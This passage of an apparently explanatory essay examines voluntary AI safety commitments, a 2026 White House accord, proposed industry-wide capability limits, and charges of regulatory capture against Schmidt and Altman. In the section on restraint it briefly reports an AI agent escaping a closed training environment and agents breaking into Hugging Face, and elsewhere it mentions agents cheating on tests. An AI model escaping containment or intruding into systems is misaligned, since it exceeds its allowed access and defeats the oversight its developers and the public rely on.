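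In the study by Wang and colleagues, the six Forum members had the six highest scores, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Some companies earned a point for sharing information about risks largely by belonging to the Forum, but that was only one of 30 indicators and explains only about three percentage points of the gap.

This result is encouraging for Schmidt, but it does not show that membership made the companies more careful. The members include the richest AI developers, which can afford large safety teams and have the most to fear from a scandal. Some companies outside the Forum mostly did not build their own models, so promises about protecting model weights hardly applied to them. A technical report can also help a willing company keep its promises, but it adds no penalty for breaking them.

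### The White House Accord of September 2026

The government brought the companies together again on 29 September 2026, when the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories promised internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight. These promises are voluntary too, although *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering whether to make them legally binding.

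The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Each must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement as saying that the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

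These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor. It is less certain what the audits will achieve. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also hires its own auditor and writes the internal standards it must meet.

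The accord also covers only six companies, fewer than the 2023 commitments did. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023 and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, are not among them. All six are American, while the earlier signatories included Canada's Cohere and Britain's Stability AI. No Chinese company signed either set of promises.

### The search for a shared limit

None of these promises set a common limit on how capable a model may become. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* had suggested that the leading developers should agree on safety principles and on ways to reduce the pressure to race. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took up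 the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

Altman and Brockman want developers to agree on limits to how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. They argue that every developer must follow the same rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

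They propose perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model predicts each next word about as well as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower numbers are better, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a certain value until they had met the safety conditions.

The proposal leaves out most of what an agreement would need. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) observes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that did not. Altman himself does not seem to think that companies can manage alone. In September he had told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI.

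Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied within days in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, which companies rarely do, and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw three problems with using perplexity as the measure. It describes a model only after the first stage of training, so it misses much of what the later stage, reinforcement learning, adds to the model's abilities. A limit on perplexity would therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Companies could also easily game the measure.

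Other measures have similar problems. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider limiting the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. They want a definition of this work that still applies if companies relabel their projects to escape the limit. Counting all of a company's work would achieve this, but it would also restrict safety research. They therefore exempt some work and accept that the limit will sometimes catch projects that do not speed up AI.

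Companies would also have to let others verify their figures, which competition makes difficult. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave the non-profit evaluator METR extensive access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. A company can therefore have a good commercial reason to hide the facts its rivals would need to trust it.

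Anthropic has since said, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. These evaluators could confirm that Anthropic was keeping a promise without passing its secrets to OpenAI. The plan covers only Anthropic, however, and a reliable agreement would need similar arrangements at every company.

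### Restraint without an agreement

The example may be too pessimistic, because companies sometimes hold back even when no agreement requires it. Constantin reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped a closed training environment. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

OpenAI slowed down even though no agreement required it to, as Schmidt would have hoped. But it did so two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, when another incident could have led to lawsuits or new laws. That threat may have acted as the penalty in the example. One company's decision under these conditions is weak evidence of what it would do if caution meant permanently losing its place to a rival.

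Companies also differed widely in how they carried out the 2023 commitments, and none faced a penalty. Wang and colleagues found public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for protecting model weights. They found no public evidence that 11 other companies that had made the same promise met any of the three.

The contrast is less stark than it looks, because some of the 11 had few weights of their own to protect. It still suggests that competition had not driven every developer down to the same low standard. But it also shows that a company's signature is a poor guide to how much evidence it will give of keeping its commitments.

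A workable agreement might begin with yes-or-no indicators like the study's. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. For instance, companies could agree that an AI agent may cheat in no more than 5 percent of a fixed set of test runs, and outside testers could check each model against that limit. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the proposal by Altman and Brockman contains such a limit or a penalty for exceeding it.

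## The charge of regulatory capture

Companies that write their own limits may choose ones that suit themselves. People who suspect this often call it regulatory capture, which means steering regulation toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. In May 2023, Schmidt and Altman made nearly opposite proposals two days apart, and critics suspected that both proposals served the industry.

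### Two accounts of capture

The best-known version of the idea comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In his view, politicians supply favourable rules and industries provide votes and money in return. The firms that gain from such a rule have a great deal at stake, while each voter loses only a little and so has little reason to study it.

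Stigler expected established firms to prefer rules that keep new firms out over cash from the government, because cash would attract new firms that claim a share. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers had fallen for decades while the freight they hauled grew enormously.

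Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. They also think some of his language exaggerates the power of business. Companies often fight costly rules and lose, and within about a decade of the article the US government had removed many of the barriers in airlines and trucking that his theory was meant to explain. His evidence was also limited. He found that states set stricter weight limits on trucks where railways ran shorter routes and therefore competed more directly with trucks, and he took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But states with long rail routes may have had fewer people per square mile, and so less reason to worry about heavy trucks.

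In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak asked why American regulators had loosened so many rules on banks before the crisis that began in 2007. He thought bribes and the promise of better-paid jobs explained only part of it. He argued that regulators had also come to believe that what the banks wanted was good for the country.

Kwak calls this cultural capture. He argues that regulators more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status and people they know socially. In one of his examples, from 2010, an executive at a large financial institution mistook a bank regulator for a member of the team setting up a new consumer protection agency, and the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you." Kwak concedes that cultural capture is very hard to prove, because an official who agrees with an industry may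 simply have found its arguments convincing.

### Whether the term fits Schmidt's proposal

Stigler's account does not fit Schmidt's proposal well. The United States had no AI regulator to capture in May 2023, and Schmidt wanted the government to hold off on making rules. He did not ask for a subsidy or a legal barrier against new companies. Stigler also thought private methods of keeping rivals out worked far less well than government ones, so on his theory an agreement among the "key players" would protect them less than a licensing law would.

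A broader definition comes closer to fitting Schmidt's claim. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry's influence on policymakers. The outcome can be weak regulation or none, and one expert they interviewed gave the example of a policy that lets the industry regulate itself. But a television interview is at most an attempt to bring about such an outcome. A critic would have to show that industry pressure kept the government from acting and that the public was worse off as a result. The White House turned to voluntary commitments two months later, but there is no sign that Schmidt's interview was the reason.

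Schmidt's claim is closest to what political scientists call agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials think they have to solve. An industry can do this before any regulator exists. Schmidt presented the limits on AI as a technical matter for the people who build it. Officials who accept that description will ask which engineers to trust and may never ask how much risk the public is willing to bear.

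Kwak's point about status applies here too. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside specialists as "old" and promote "the builders" as the people who really understand AI. The expert was not discussing Schmidt, but Schmidt's sentence about non-industry people also ties expertise to where a person works.

### Direct replies to Schmidt

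Few writers seem to have answered Schmidt's May 2023 remarks directly. Fortune reported them without disputing them. Al-Sibai gave the clearest reply in the Futurism article quoted earlier, *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*, objecting that the creators of AI "have a clear conflict of interest".

This charge concerns AI companies. Al-Sibai did not use the term regulatory capture or mention Schmidt's own investments. She offered little argument beyond saying that AI executives were so excited about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) that their views on regulation were easy to guess.

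Those views have been harder to guess than Al-Sibai expected. Altman asked for licensing within days of Schmidt's interview. In June 2026 Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2026), proposed that an independent body with industry backing and federal oversight set safety standards for frontier models, but the audits it verified would be voluntary. Al-Sibai's basic objection still holds, because a company can ask for regulation and prefer the kind that burdens it least.

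### Schmidt's investments and government roles

When Schmidt said that he would rather have "the current companies" set the boundaries, he had invested in at least one of them. In May 2021 Anthropic named him among the investors in its first large funding round, which raised $124 million. In June 2023, a month after the NBC interview, the French AI developer Mistral announced a funding round in which he also took part. His fortune came mainly from Google shares, but he had left the board of its parent company, Alphabet, in 2019, and it is unclear how many Alphabet shares he still held in May 2023. NBC's post identified him only as a former Google chief executive.

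Schmidt had also advised the government on AI while investing in the industry. The National Security Commission on AI, which he chaired, recommended federal spending that could have benefited companies in which he had a stake. His investments do not make the recommendation wrong, since many people without such investments also feared falling behind China.

The most serious reports concerned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president. In March 2022 Politico reported on the office's close ties to Schmidt Futures, Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture. Winters (2022) summarised the findings in *Playing Both Sides*, a commentary for the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the office, where he later became chief of staff, and it had similar arrangements for other staff. Winters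 added that Schmidt was "heavily invested in AI companies".

One member of the office's legal team had become "increasingly concerned about the influence this organization was able to have", according to The Daily Beast. Rachel Wallace, then the office's general counsel, later filed a whistleblower complaint about possible conflicts of interest. In *Working the Refs*, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted at least 24 fellows whom the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit, had placed in government posts through an effort Schmidt helped fund. The group argues that many of these posts matched his private financial interests.

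In January 2023 Senator Charles Grassley asked the science office about these arrangements. Grassley (2023) cited Politico's finding that White House officials sometimes treated the Federation and Schmidt Futures as interchangeable. He also noted that Schmidt Futures reportedly was one of more than twenty backers of the Federation's project and provided less than 30 percent of the money.

Schmidt Futures replied that it had supported the employees through a "talent hub" that the Federation set up in 2021. This explains how the money reached them, but not whether they might have hesitated to displease the donor. A better defence is that the government had jobs it could not pay for. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that some government roles have no funding or need it from a third party.

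Schmidt complained that hardly anyone in government understood AI, and his money helped put people with scientific training there. He may have wanted to fix the shortage, to gain influence, or both. The reports establish that he had access and a possible conflict of interest, but not that an official changed a decision about AI to suit him.

### Altman's request for licensing

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also proposed tests for dangerous abilities and audits by independent experts. He said that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers, and that he owned no shares in OpenAI.

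Critics saw this as the barrier to new firms that Stigler had described. If a licence cost $10 million in lawyers, tests and paperwork, it would take 1 percent of a year's revenue from a company that earns $1 billion and all of it from a start-up that earns $10 million. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman and also favoured a new agency, warned at the hearing that heavy requirements could keep out small companies while doing little for safety. Later that year Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman and other AI executives of attempting regulatory capture.

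LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest in the dispute. It gave away its models for others to download and alter, and a strict licensing law could have ended that. Wei and colleagues cite LeCun among the industry figures whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests.

Critics could accuse Schmidt of protecting AI companies from government, and Altman of using government to keep out their competitors. But if critics would suspect an executive whatever he proposed, their suspicion is little help in judging either proposal. To be useful, the charge has to explain how a particular rule would enrich the company at the public's expense.

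The effect of Altman's plan on smaller firms depends largely on where the threshold is set. A licence required only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train would exempt most start-ups. One of Wei's experts thought the worry about barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when companies spend a billion dollars on training, since the expense already keeps small firms out. But as training becomes cheaper, a fixed threshold will come to cover smaller developers.

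Schmidt's plan would not require start-ups to obtain a licence. Its danger is that established companies could set lax limits or tailor them to their own products, and no outsider could overrule them.

### Telling self-interest from sincere advice

One test of the charge is whether executives say the same thing in private as in public. Wei and colleagues write that many companies that publicly support AI regulation are much less supportive in private. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while Altman was travelling the world calling for regulation. Perrigo's report makes it harder to take the Senate testimony at face value, though OpenAI could reply that a supporter of regulation may still object to a particular draft.

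Altman had changed his position by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful AI. If he had wanted licences mainly to shut out rivals, or had thought them essential for safety, he had little reason to give them up, because by then OpenAI had more rivals and the models were more capable. Washington's turn against regulation in the meantime may explain the change better than either motive.

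Schmidt's proposals for social media would have put new duties on YouTube, which Google owns, so he supported some rules that could hurt Google. He had also warned against early AI regulation since 2018, well before he invested in Anthropic. This consistency suggests that he believed what he said, though he already had a fortune in Google shares when he first gave that warning.

### The interviews by Wei and colleagues

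Wei and colleagues studied how the industry as a whole influences policy, which anecdotes about two executives cannot show. They conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts included a congressional staff member, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most worked in the United States, and four of the interviews were with experts from British or European organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

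| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials receive | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting came first partly because companies offer their own rules as a starting point for legislation. One expert said announcements such as the White House commitments "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Another said companies like to argue over technical details, where they know more than officials, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics. Schmidt's argument would make the whole discussion about technical details.

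The experts worried more about Schmidt's kind of proposal than Altman's. A majority feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none, while only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. Most did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

The sample was small and not random, and the table counts opinions about what matters rather than cases of influence. A company employee might have described the same meetings as useful technical advice. Wei and colleagues themselves say some industry participation is desirable, especially when it gives officials expertise they lack.

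In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they call capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied them were that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape and that the national interest requires restraint in regulating. Schmidt has made similar arguments, for example that a pause in AI development would benefit China. But an argument can serve an industry and still be correct, and the researchers say they did not try to measure how far capture has gone.

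### Wheeler's case against self-regulation

Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, from 2013 to 2017. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a September essay for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler (2026) wrote about the need to ensure that AI companies make decisions with the public interest in mind. He was addressing the industry's position in 2026, not Schmidt's interview.

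In *Governing the AI Transition*, Wheeler (2026) argued that without rules, companies can "act unilaterally in their own interest". Criticizing the Trump administration's AI policy framework, he wrote, "Power does not regulate itself." He wanted publicly accountable democratic institutions to write the rules. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the White House accord of September 2026 left the companies free to define their own oversight.

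This case holds even if executives are sincere, because they still answer to investors and the public cannot vote them out if they accept too much risk. Wheeler accepts part of Schmidt's worry about premature rules. In the essay on the AI transition, he warned that lawmakers tend to define the future by what they know today, which makes it hard for them to keep up with fast-moving technology.

### Answers to the charge

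Schmidt's defenders can reply that his motives do not make his argument wrong. If nobody outside the industry could understand AI, that would be true no matter how much he had invested. His investments are a reason to check his claim against other evidence, such as the work of the British testing institute.

Wheeler's own career shows that a person's background can be a poor guide to their conduct. He led the trade associations of the cable television and wireless industries before he became their regulator. But in 2015, over the big cable companies' opposition, he pushed through rules requiring internet providers to treat all traffic equally. Brookings, which publishes his criticism of the AI companies, receives donations from Google, Amazon and Meta.

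A self-interested proposal can also be a good one. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body, a commentary published by Brookings called the idea "obviously self-serving" but argued that such standards could also protect the public if the government implemented them properly.

Regulators also need expertise, and much of it is in the industry, which makes capture more likely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who know they lack expertise will seek it from the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. Schmidt could use this to argue that a regulator would repeat what the companies told it. To remedy this, Wei and colleagues favour funding technical expertise in government and civil society, so that officials can consult people outside the companies.

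Government rules can entrench large companies too, as Stigler argued. Carrigan and Coglianese note that a new rule raises newcomers' relative costs whenever it exempts existing firms. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to shut out competitors. It predicts pressure from other groups as well, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, whose livelihoods AI threatens. If so, a regulator might serve those groups' interests rather than the AI industry's.

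A contributor to Lawfare proposes a compromise modeled on American finance, where industry bodies regulate their own members under federal supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, for example, writes rules for stockbrokers and can fine or expel them, but the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of its rules. The proposal resembles the milder, "industry first" reading of Schmidt's remarks. AI companies would still strongly influence the drafting, so the arrangement would protect the public only if the supervising agency knew enough to recognize a bad rule and was independent enough to reject it.
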